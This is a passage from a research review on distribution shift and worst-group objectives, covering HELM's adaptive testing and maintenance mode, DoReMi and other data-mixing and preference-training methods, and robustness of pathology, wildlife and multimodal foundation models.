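Secret training data still makes it hard to test for shifts like those in WILDS. AHELM's list of models gives a date when the training data end for only three of the 14 audio models, and a parameter count for only two. The researchers think the models may well have trained on the public recordings used to test them. The center's own benchmarks can only reduce this problem. For example, two of the tests in HELM Long Context use novels in which the tests' creators changed the main characters' names, so that a model can't simply recall the plot.

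This obstacle doesn't apply to accuracy by group, which VHELM and AHELM both report for commercial models whose developers disclose very little. HELM's text leaderboards could have reported it too, using CivilComments.

### One ability score per model

In June 2025 the center introduced a way to cut costs further by asking each model fewer questions. Its adaptive testing uses the Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing. Each language model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and

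probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. The researchers first estimated the difficulty of more than 78,000 questions from the answers of 183 models. For a new model, the software then picks questions that the model has about an even chance of getting right. These are the most informative, since a correct answer to an easy question reveals little about the model's ability. On CivilComments, this method estimated the ability of Llama 3.1 8B more accurately than random selection did over the first 200 questions.

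The method predicts individual answers reasonably well. Given one right and one wrong answer that the researchers had held back, it assigned the higher probability to the right one 83% of the time, on average over 22 datasets. This makes it useful for reproducing a leaderboard with few resources.

Stanford CRFM reports a correlation of 0.99 between estimated ability and average score on CivilComments, with identical rankings. The rankings are identical because, in the Rasch model, when two models answer the same questions, their estimated abilities depend only on how many they get right, not on which ones. The two moderation models in the earlier example, each right on 87 of 100 comments, would therefore get the same ability estimate, although one is wrong on most comments about the minority.

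Adaptive testing can make such a problem harder to notice, because questions are chosen by difficulty and very few may be about the minority. A developer could instead estimate a separate ability for each group, but this would require group labels and more questions, so adaptive testing would shorten the test by less.

In a University of Oxford thesis, Kearns (2026) argues more broadly that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, although errors in the answer key or test questions in the training data can distort the scores. The Rasch model estimates how well a model does on questions like those in the dataset, but it can't show whether the same ability carries over to another hospital, dialect or style of prompt.

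### Maintenance mode

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the code running as their time allows but will not add new features to the software or new evaluations to the leaderboards. They still accept code for notable new models and datasets, so other researchers can use HELM to run their own tests. The project's summary, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists efficiency, bias and toxicity as examples of what the software can measure besides accuracy, and does not mention robustness.

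The published prompts and answers remain available, so others can recalculate scores by group wherever a dataset has group labels. Testing the old models on newly edited text may not be possible, because companies may withdraw the models or change the interfaces HELM uses to reach them.

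## Worst-group objectives in language-model training, 2019 to 2026

By the end of 2023, HELM's main text leaderboard no longer reported any worst-case accuracy. But researchers, including some who had worked on WILDS or HELM, kept using worst-group objectives to train language models. The groups were at first the topics a user might write about, and later included sources of text, countries, reasoning tasks and levels of difficulty. In several of these projects, the main benefit was faster training.

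### Protecting rare topics

Adding data can make a language model worse at what its users need. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Oren, Sagawa and their Stanford colleagues, including Hashimoto and Liang, trained one model on Yelp restaurant reviews and another on 10% reviews and 90% news. On new reviews, the first had a perplexity of 32 and the second had a perplexity of 43. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The team wanted one model that would do well on reviews, news or any mixture of the two, without knowing in advance which it would be given.

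They started from CVaR, the average loss on the worst fraction α of the data. Applied to single sentences, it failed badly, with a perplexity above 80, because the worst sentences are often garbled ones that no user would write. So they sorted the sentences into ten topics by the words they contain and let only the proportions of the topics vary:

min over θ of max over q of Σ q(z) · [L_z(θ) − H_z], for all q with q(z) ≤ p(z)/α

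p(z) is the share of topic z in the training data, q(z) is its share in the worst-case mixture, L_z is the model's average loss on the topic, and H_z is the lowest average loss any model could reach on it. With α = 0.2, a topic can count for at most five times its share of the data. Suppose three topics make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, and the bracketed quantity is highest for the first and lowest for the third. The worst-case mixture gives the first topic 50%, its limit, and the second topic the other 50%.

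Oren and colleagues subtracted H_z, the lowest possible loss on topic z, because some text is harder to predict however good the model is. Suppose the loss is 5.0 on news, where the best possible is 4.9, and 4.0 on reviews, where the best possible is 3.4. Without the subtraction, training would concentrate on news, where the model can improve by only 0.1, and neglect reviews, where it can improve by 0.6. Nobody knows the true H_z, so they estimated it with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. The estimate can be too high or too low, as long as the error is about the same for every topic.

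When reviews made up 10% of the training data, the method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, reversing about half of the increase caused by adding news. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Without the baseline, the model focused almost entirely on news. The method requires a guess at α, and the most cautious setting raised perplexity by about 2 points when the training data contained only reviews. The test conditions were also favourable, since there were only two sources, they were very different, and the target was rare in the training data.

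### How DoReMi chooses a training mixture

Developers have to decide how much text from each source goes into a model's pretraining data. Many relied on intuition, while others tuned the proportions on benchmark tasks, which could mean training thousands of models. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used group DRO to choose the proportions without using benchmark tasks. Sang Michael Xie, who had worked on both WILDS and HELM, did the research as an intern at Google DeepMind, and Liang was a co-author.

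The method has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, in the ordinary way on a default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. The groups are the sources of text, and the loss is the "excess loss", the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text. Sources with a high excess loss gain weight.
3. Average each source's weight over the whole of the proxy's training, and discard the proxy.
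4. Sample text in these proportions and train a large model on it in the ordinary way.

In the second step, the proxy minimizes

max over w of Σ wᵢ · [Lᵢ(proxy) − Lᵢ(reference)]

where the weights w add up to 1. The reference model does the same job as the baseline H_z in the 2019 method, but it is a much better estimate than a model that sees one word at a time. A high excess loss means that a model of this size can learn the text and the proxy hasn't yet. Text that is nearly random has a high loss under both models, so it gains little weight. In practice, the algorithm counts negative excess losses as zero, token by token, and gives every source a small minimum weight.

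Xie and colleagues tested this on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. General web text rose from 11% of the mixture to 61%, while biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture scored 6.5 points higher on average across five tasks than one trained on the default mixture. It matched the other model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one, so reaching the same accuracy took less than half as much computation overall.

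Loss also fell on all 22 sources, even those whose share DoReMi had sharply reduced, and on the worst source it fell from 1.71 to 1.46. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and learns little from more examples of nearly random text, so extra training on the text in between can improve predictions everywhere. The gains were smaller on GLaM, a Google dataset with only eight sources, where a second round of DoReMi did about as well as proportions that Google had tuned on the benchmark tasks themselves.

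### Why the aim became speed

The DoReMi paper contrasts its purpose with that of earlier DRO methods, which were meant to produce robust models. DoReMi uses DRO "to optimize the data for training larger models more efficiently". Part of the original motive remains, because the developer still doesn't know which tasks the model will face, but DoReMi uses the robust model only to find the domain weights.

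The 1-billion-parameter proxy had a higher loss than an ordinarily trained model of the same size on all 22 sources. On the worst source, its loss was 2.11, compared with 1.94 for the ordinary model. Yet an ordinary model trained on the proxy's mixture beat one trained on the default mixture on 19 of the 22 sources. The researchers suspect that rescaling a source's loss, as group DRO does, works less well in larger models than sampling more text from that source.

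The final model therefore has no worst-group objective. It minimizes average loss on a different mixture, and its training doesn't adjust if it falls behind on one source. Sagawa and colleagues had shown that fixed weights can't always reproduce the group DRO solution. The two proxy sizes also produced different weights, with the larger proxy giving more weight to a different collection of web pages. Fixed weights do have a lasting effect on a language model because its loss stays well above zero, unlike that of the image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly.

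A source of text is also a poor proxy for a group of people. Web pages contain many dialects, and raising the share of web pages to 61% doesn't show how any one dialect is affected. Xie and colleagues cite the 2018 autocomplete study and suggest that methods like DoReMi could reduce disparities between majority and minority groups. Their main experiments don't test this, because they report results by source and by task.

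### Comparisons with simpler mixtures

DoReMi's gains on the Pile were measured against a mixture that the Pile's creators had chosen by rough judgment. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a stricter baseline of equal amounts of text from every source. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of sources and measured the average perplexity across the sources in each combination.

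| Sources | Perplexity with equal shares | Change with DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, Stack Exchange | 16.5 | −0.3 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.2 | −0.2 |
| Scientific papers, books, Stack Exchange | 35.1 | −0.4 |
| GitHub code, web pages | 36.0 | +5.3 |
| GitHub code, web pages, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | +0.7 |

DoReMi, which needed two extra training runs, did slightly better than equal shares in three of the six combinations of sources and much worse in two. None of the four published mixing methods in the comparison beat equal shares every time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to wrong assumptions about how training on one source affects the others. DoReMi's update rule in effect assumes that text from a source improves predictions only for that source. It failed on exactly the three combinations that included both code and web pages, but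 six combinations are too few to identify the cause.

A study at Meta reached a similar conclusion with larger models. Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, compared nine ways of choosing a mixture, including three versions of DoReMi, for models with up to 4.1 billion parameters. UniMax performed best, both when data were plentiful and when they were scarce. It is a simple rule that spreads training as evenly as possible over the sources but limits how often text is repeated, and it requires no preliminary training. The limit matters because sources differ in size. If a collection of books with 5 billion tokens made up 5% of a training run of 1.6 trillion tokens, the model would train on every book 16 times.

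*Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) instead changes the mixture during the main training run. Its method favours the sources with the highest current loss, without subtracting a reference model's loss, and the paper reports more efficient training than with fixed mixtures.

These results are evidence against DoReMi as a reliable way to speed up training. They are weaker evidence about worst-group performance, because the *Aioli* and Meta comparisons both rank mixtures by their results across all sources or tasks. A mixture could rank lower and still do better on its weakest source.

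### Whose preferences count

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use these judgments to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods normally minimize an average loss, which favours the majority.

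Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from people who prefer answer A and 20% from people who prefer B, and the model has no information about who is asking. Average loss is lowest when the model gives A an 80% chance of being the better answer. The loss is then 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. A worst-group objective moves the estimate to 50%, where both groups have a loss of 0.69. This reduces the minority's loss but raises the average from 0.50 to 0.69, and the model no longer ranks either answer above the other.

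*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) accepts this kind of trade-off. It learns a separate reward function for each group and trains the language model to maximize the lowest group's reward. It justifies this objective with the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, much as Hashimoto and colleagues appealed to Rawls in 2018.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, instead put the group's identity in the prompt, so the model can answer differently for each group. Their objective is

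min over θ of max over g of L_DPO(θ; comparisons from group g)

and, as in group DRO, groups with higher losses gain weight during training. They tested the approach on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country supplied between 309 and 712 examples. The preferred answer was the country's most popular one, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. Over five runs, the group-weighted version of a close relative of DPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-off country than the unweighted version, and the countries' losses were closer together. Two countries had started out behind, and the algorithm gave them the most weight.

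This design protects each country as a group, but not the people in it who disagree with its most popular answer. If 45% of Nigerians chose that answer, the other 55% are treated as preferring it too. Naming the country also removes the conflict in the example above, and ordinary users seldom begin by stating their group. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant advantage when the groups were equally large and about equally hard to learn.

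Two other studies don't use named groups. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) infers the groups from the data. In its comparison, group DRO with these groups did better than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) returns to the divergence ball and trains both the reward model and the language model for the worst distribution within it. The 2018 objection to such balls applies in part, since a reward model that picks the better of two answers is a classifier. But RLHF also uses the size of the rewards, so changing the reward model could still change the language model.

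### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics. In a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model tries each problem several times and learns from the attempts that score above its own average. The "group" in the name is this set of attempts and has nothing to do with group DRO. (The 2024 method for survey answers happens to have the same abbreviation.)

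Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, trained models on several reasoning tasks at once and aimed to raise accuracy on the worst task. They couldn't simply use group DRO, because GRPO's loss can be zero both when every attempt at a problem fails and when every attempt succeeds, so a task the model can't do at all may look the same as one it has mastered. They instead set the task weights using the rewards, which differ between the two cases.

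The model also learns nothing from problems where all its attempts get the same score. If this happens with 80% of the problems in one task and 20% in another, equal sampling gives the second task four times as many useful problems. Their algorithm compensates by drawing more problems from the first task. When they weighted tasks strictly by lowest reward, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst, and after the early steps the model got almost no training on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They therefore also took into account how fast each task was improving.

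Ramesh and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, logic puzzles and a task that requires inferring a rule from examples, first at one level of difficulty and then at three. Worst-task accuracy was 16 to 28 points higher than with GRPO. It was 6 points higher than with DAPO, a fairer comparison because DAPO is a variant of GRPO that already replaces uninformative problems. In the larger test, the setting that gave the best worst-task accuracy also lowered average accuracy. With a model of 7 billion parameters and a mixture of mathematics, science and rule inference, the method reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy of 25% in 5.5 hours, compared with 13.3 hours for DAPO. They note that the method covers only tasks in the training mixture, just as group DRO covers only hospitals in the training data.

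In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) sorted mathematics problems into groups by how often the model had recently solved them, so problems changed groups as the model improved. One of their two methods gives more weight to groups with a higher average loss. The other keeps the weights fixed and varies the number of attempts per problem between groups, with an average of four. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts was right.

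| Model size (parameters) | GRPO (%) | Extra weight (%) | Extra attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which can inflate the results for all three methods. In a smaller test, the extra weight raised worst-group accuracy from 33.9% to 39.6%. But reallocating attempts helped overall performance about as much as changing the weights did, so much of the benefit probably comes from using computation on problems that the model can still learn from. The groups also don't correspond to any set of users. Unlike a hospital or a dialect community, they change as the model trains, because a problem leaves the "hard" group as soon as the model learns to solve it.

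### Use outside research papers

The best-documented choice of mixture for a released model was based on average rather than worst-group loss. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They train many very small models on different mixtures, use the results to predict how any mixture would perform on each of 52 tasks, and choose the one with the lowest predicted average loss, subject to limits on repeated text. They mention DoReMi but consider their own approach simpler to implement, and they cite earlier analysis suggesting that DoReMi's update rule is not the best available. Because they predict loss separately for each task, they could have minimized the worst predicted loss instead, after subtracting a baseline for each task as Oren and colleagues did.

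DoReMi remains a standard comparison in data-mixing research, including *GEM* (2026). The DoReMi paper acknowledges discussions with members of the team behind Google's Bard chatbot, which suggests interest but doesn't show that the team used the method. None of these papers documents a widely used commercial model trained with a worst-group objective, but adoption outside research can't be ruled out because companies seldom publish their data mixtures or the details of their preference training.

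## Whether large pretrained models still fail under shift, 2023 to 2026

How well large pretrained models cope with new hospitals, cameras and users on their own affects how much worst-group training and benchmarks like WILDS are still needed, and how much HELM lost by leaving out distribution shift. Research since 2023 has found that pretrained models usually lose less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input than models trained from scratch. But they still pick up misleading patterns from the data developers use to adapt them, and larger models have not solved this in pathology, where the evidence is best.

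### Distribution shift restated for foundation models

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS held a workshop on distribution shifts in New Orleans on 15 December 2023, with foundation models as its theme. Some of the organizers came from Stanford, and the speakers included Aditi Raghunathan and Ludwig Schmidt, who had both worked on *Accuracy on the Line*. The organizers noted that fine-tuned foundation models had the best results on several WILDS datasets but still performed substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution. They asked which features of the models, such as size or the variety of pretraining data, were responsible for these results, and whether larger models did worse on any shifts.

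WILDS compares a task's training data with its test data, while the workshop also counted differences between the pretraining data and the task as distribution shift. On this view, reinforcement learning from human feedback is an attempt to deal with distribution shift, because it adapts a model trained on web text to following instructions. This broader definition covers much of the work on language models, but the shift is harder to measure because few developers publish their pretraining data. One speaker asked whether OpenAI's image model CLIP generalizes well mainly because its training data contain pictures similar to the test pictures. If so, its good results on sketches might not carry over to subjects that are rare on the web.

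### What pretraining can and can't fix

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, tried to explain why pretraining helps with some shifts and not others. They compared 55 pretrained image models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. They measured effective robustness, the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. On sketches of the ImageNet classes, some pretrained models had a large advantage. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs similar to the originals, none gained more than 1.8 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs.

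Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with biases in the fine-tuning data. A model trained only on daytime photographs may fail at night because it has to extrapolate to something it has never seen, a problem typical of domain generalization. A model can also fail on familiar kinds of picture because its training data is biased, which is typical of subpopulation shift. If 90% of the cats in the data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the model will tend to judge by the setting and do badly where most cats are outdoors.

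They proved a version of this for logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives each feature of the input a weight. If the fine-tuning inputs leave some directions unused, gradient descent ends at

final weights = w* + r

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data, and r is the part of the starting weights at right angles to all the fine-tuning inputs. Suppose there are two features, and the second is lighting, which is 0 in every daytime picture. Its weight never changes, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the feature it multiplies. A pretrained model that starts with weights of 0.5 and 2 might end at 1.4 and 2, and a model that starts at −0.3 and 0.1 would then end at 1.4 and 0.1. The two agree on every daytime picture. On a night picture with features of 0.5 and −1, their scores are −1.3 and 0.6, so they give opposite answers.

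If the first feature is the indoor or outdoor setting, fine-tuning moves its weight to whatever fits the biased data best, even if pretraining set that weight to zero. More pretraining can't prevent this, because w* doesn't depend on where training started.

The theorem assumes that training runs to convergence and that no linear classifier separates the data perfectly. If one does, the weights keep growing, and the part left over from pretraining matters less and less. Kumar and colleagues had shown that a deep network can also lose useful features in directions that the fine-tuning data never use, so real fine-tuning may preserve less than the theorem suggests.

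To test the idea on real networks, the researchers altered ImageNet in four ways and compared pretrained models with one trained from scratch.

| Difference between training and test images | New kind of input? | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A colour tint that matched the class in half the training images becomes random | No | Close to zero |
| Common and rare classes swap frequencies | No | Close to zero |
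| Images have a tint for the first time | Yes | Substantial |
| Images are upside down | Yes | Substantial |

Training the head first, as Kumar and colleagues had recommended, did not change the first two results. Pretraining did help somewhat when the tint matched the class in 90% of the training images instead of half. The researchers suggest that counterexamples were so rare at 90% that learning from them was a kind of extrapolation.

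Natural shifts mix the two problems, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from sketches and used it to sort the sketches by how closely they resembled ImageNet. Pretraining helped much more with the sketches that looked unlike ImageNet, even after a correction for difficulty. But the similar group was very small, with only 162 of the 50,889 sketches. A set of 30,000 paintings, sculptures and cartoons showed the same pattern, with 588 images in the similar group.

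If pretraining and debiasing methods solve different problems, a developer should gain by using both. The researchers tried this on the satellite images from WILDS, where a model must handle images from later years and do well in every region. They combined a pretrained CLIP network with the last-layer retraining that Kirichenko and colleagues had used on Waterbirds. Each method raised worst-region accuracy above the trend for models trained from scratch, and the combination raised it most. The two methods mostly corrected different images, which supports the argument more strongly than the total gain does.

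They also tried to remove the bias from the data. In the CelebA face dataset, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. The researchers edited photographs of women to change only the hair colour, so that every face appeared once as blond and once as not blond. A CLIP model fine-tuned on just 64 of these images had high accuracy and high effective robustness, whereas fine-tuning it on all of CelebA produced very little effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on the edited images needed many more to reach similar accuracy and were worse at applying what they had learned from women to men.

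Developers can therefore rely on pretraining for variety and focus on building a small, carefully balanced dataset, which is more useful advice than "use a bigger model". But they still have to know which bias to remove, as with group DRO. The study also covers only fully fine-tuned models. Prompted models have no fine-tuning data to bias them and are often more robust, though they usually do worse on the task's own data. They can still have biases from pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a network whose sensitivity to tennis balls, an ImageNet class, survived fine-tuning on a dataset without that class.

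### Pathology models still recognize the hospital

Several companies and universities have pretrained large models on microscope images of tissue. Developers typically run slides through one of these models and train a small classifier on the resulting features. A new hospital can cause both kinds of failure, because its stains and scanners may be unfamiliar and because hospital may correlate with diagnosis in the training data. The Cancer Genome Atlas is a public collection with slides from more than 140 institutions. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), each of its source codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model that recognizes the source could therefore identify the type of cancer without using the cells.

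*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten public models and found that all of them strongly encoded which hospital an image came from. Classification errors came from confusion with images of other classes from the same hospital. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 20 models with a benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 28 kinds of tissue from 34 medical centres. A classifier could identify a slide's hospital from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the team work.

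PathoROB's main score, the robustness index, looks at which images a model places closest together:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours with the same kind of tissue from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours with a different kind of tissue from the same hospital. A model with 60 SO neighbours and 40 OS neighbours scores 0.6. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. On slides from the Camelyon collection, which also supplied the tumour data in WILDS, Phikon-v2 grouped images first by hospital, while Virchow2 grouped them first by whether the tissue was healthy.

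Features that encode the hospital do no harm if the final classifier ignores that information. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers ignore it in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*. For each of four cancer datasets, they took slides from two hospitals and built training sets of equal size with increasingly strong links between hospital and diagnosis. They measured the link by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (each diagnosis comes from only one hospital). With equal numbers of each diagnosis and from each hospital, V is 0.5 if hospital A supplies 75% of the malignant slides and 25% of the benign ones. Hospital and diagnosis were never linked in the test slides, so any fall in accuracy came from the change in the training set.

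For most models on most datasets, accuracy fell as the link grew stronger. The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over the whole range of V. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. The table covers one of the two methods tested for combining a slide's patches into one prediction.

| Model | Skin | Lymph node | Breast | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
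| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 |
| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Kaiko | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 |

CONCH and KEEP, which learned from text as well as images, did far better than the others on breast and lung cancer. On breast cancer they held up well even when the link was strong. This qualifies the rule that pretraining doesn't help with biased data. Here the pretrained network stayed frozen, and if its features carry little information about the hospital, a classifier trained on them is less able to use the hospital as a shortcut. But KEEP had the lowest score on lymph nodes, so training with text doesn't guarantee a good result. The averages also reflect skill at the task as well as robustness, so a poor model scores low even if its accuracy never falls.

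Carretero and colleagues then tried ComBat, a standard statistical correction that removes each hospital's typical offset and spread from the features. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and method, and raised it in the other 14. A generic correction may remove useful information along with the differences between hospitals.

### Targeted training still helps

Methods that use knowledge of the cause have done better. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, studied 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients with eight pathology models. For every model, a linear classifier trained on one collection identified which of five scanners had produced the slides in another with at least 98.6% accuracy. They then trained networks on the models' features to predict survival from colorectal cancer, and compared the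 predictions for different slides from the same patient. One slide came from a British laboratory, and they had stained another in Norway and scanned it on five machines. Two slides from the same patient got the same classification about 80% of the time with the least consistent model and 90–93% with the six most consistent.

To fix this, the team trained the small network on the same tissue scanned by different machines, with two extra penalties. One penalizes differences between the features of matching areas, relative to those of other patients, and the other penalizes differences between the final predictions. Agreement rose above 95% for six of the eight models, with similar or better accuracy in predicting survival. In a second task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the method raised the AUC of networks using Virchow2 from 0.64 to 0.73. AUC is the chance that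 a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Unlike CORAL, which matched only the overall statistics of the features, this method uses matching scans that show which differences come from the machine.

The weight on the penalties needs tuning. Too much weight makes predictions more consistent but less accurate, and the best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 across models and tasks.

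SPECTRA, a method from another group, changes the pathology models themselves. It adds small modules, with fewer than 5% as many parameters as the original model, and trains them on an existing public collection of tissue stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. The model learns to match images of the same tissue location across stains or scanners. This raised the robustness index of all seven models tested.

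| Model | Robustness index before | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 |

The researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so these scores are probably somewhat inflated. But the models also got better at matching tissue across scanners and stains that were not used in SPECTRA training, and every model's average score on 38 other classification tasks improved. A few hundred training steps brought Phikon-v2 close to models that had started far ahead of it. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar gain, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87 across ten models. The SPECTRA researchers object that that paper had not described its method as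 of September 2026, so nobody could repeat the work.

Better features don't guarantee the calibrated probabilities that a clinic also needs. SPECTRA made calibration worse for several models. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites studies in which a change of scanner hardly affected how models ranked cases but shifted the probabilities they gave. Suppose a laboratory sends every case above 0.5 to a specialist, and a new scanner lowers all the probabilities by 0.1. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but cancers that used to score 0.55 now score 0.45, and no specialist sees them. HELM's later leaderboards, which dropped calibration, wouldn't show this fault either.

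### The evidence in favour of scale

There is also good evidence that scale helps. Across the 20 models in PathoROB, those trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692), and BIFOLD reports that larger models with more diverse training data were among the best. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared 12 pathology models with two older image networks of the type used in WILDS. They imitated a shift by grouping similar images and keeping whole groups out of training. The strongest large and mid-sized pathology models lost about 0.07 in AUC on average, while the older networks and some smaller pathology models lost as much as 0.36. A developer who replaced a 2020 network with one of the better pathology models would probably gain a great deal.

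But robustness to image changes such as noise and staining stopped improving beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters, and models with more than a billion did no better. Under the imitation shift, the correlation between parameter count and AUC was only 0.22. This is an indirect test, because the shift is between groups of similar images rather than between hospitals. It also concerns model size, whereas PathoROB's correlation concerns the amount of training data. The two results are consistent if more varied slides help and extra parameters alone do not. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* also concludes that the diversity of the data matters more than its volume.

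*Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its three models are the most robust available and achieve the best combination of robustness and accuracy. If so, the two aims need not conflict. But Aignostics, which made the models, also helped create PathoROB, and BIFOLD says the company designed Atlas 2 to address the weaknesses PathoROB had exposed. The result is therefore stronger evidence for large-scale training with robustness as an explicit aim than for scale alone.

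Labelled data from the site where a model is used still have a large effect on its performance there. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) reports that adding even a small share of training data from the second site quickly improved performance at that site. Koh and colleagues had seen the same effect on Camelyon17 when they moved a single slide into the training set. The grading study covers only two sites, but its results agree with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the data used for adaptation remain important when the pretrained model is good.

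### Wildlife and satellite images

The best published results on iWildCam, the wildlife camera dataset in WILDS, come from large models pretrained on images and text. Their advantage depends partly on having plenty of labelled photographs. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) trained models on 1%, 10% and 20% of the iWildCam training set. The smallest share was 1,370 photographs for 182 classes. With these smaller training sets, models pretrained only on ImageNet could do better on new cameras than CLIP, which was pretrained on about 400 million image-text pairs. The same was true on Camelyon17. On iWildCam, a smaller network also did better than a larger one of the same kind.

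Singh and colleagues found that no single model was best across datasets, and that methods that improved robustness with full training sets often failed with small ones. The most reliable method with CLIP was to average the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models, which keeps some of what the model learned in pretraining. In conservation, labelling is expensive and rare species appear in few pictures, so a wildlife agency with a thousand labelled photographs can't assume that the model that did best on the full benchmark is the right one for it.

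*StarFT* (2025) uses a language model to describe features that are likely to be spurious, then uses the descriptions when fine-tuning a model like CLIP, so the developer has less guessing to do about which features are misleading. It improved accuracy on both familiar and new data for iWildCam and for the satellite images. The method works only for features that a language model can identify and describe, which may not include a subtle difference between two scanners.

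### Questions about pictures, and text

Multimodal models answer questions about images without any fine-tuning for the task, so their spurious correlations come from general training. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) looked for such correlations in real questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. It used people, models and altered images to identify the errors caused by a misleading feature, and found 124 types of spurious correlation. Each type was tested with the original question and ten synthetic ones. The best of 15 models answered only 37.1% of the questions correctly.

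That figure doesn't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because the benchmark starts from questions that a leading model had already failed. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The more lasting result is that fine-tuning on synthetic examples of many spurious patterns raised accuracy to 78.4%, apparently by teaching a model to attend to the whole image. The gain seemed to extend to patterns not in the fine-tuning data, which could not have been tested with Waterbirds because it has only one spurious pattern. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (Wu, Huang and Wu, 2025) also improved on existing methods by training against misleading cues in text and images, but it covered only sarcasm detection and sentiment analysis.

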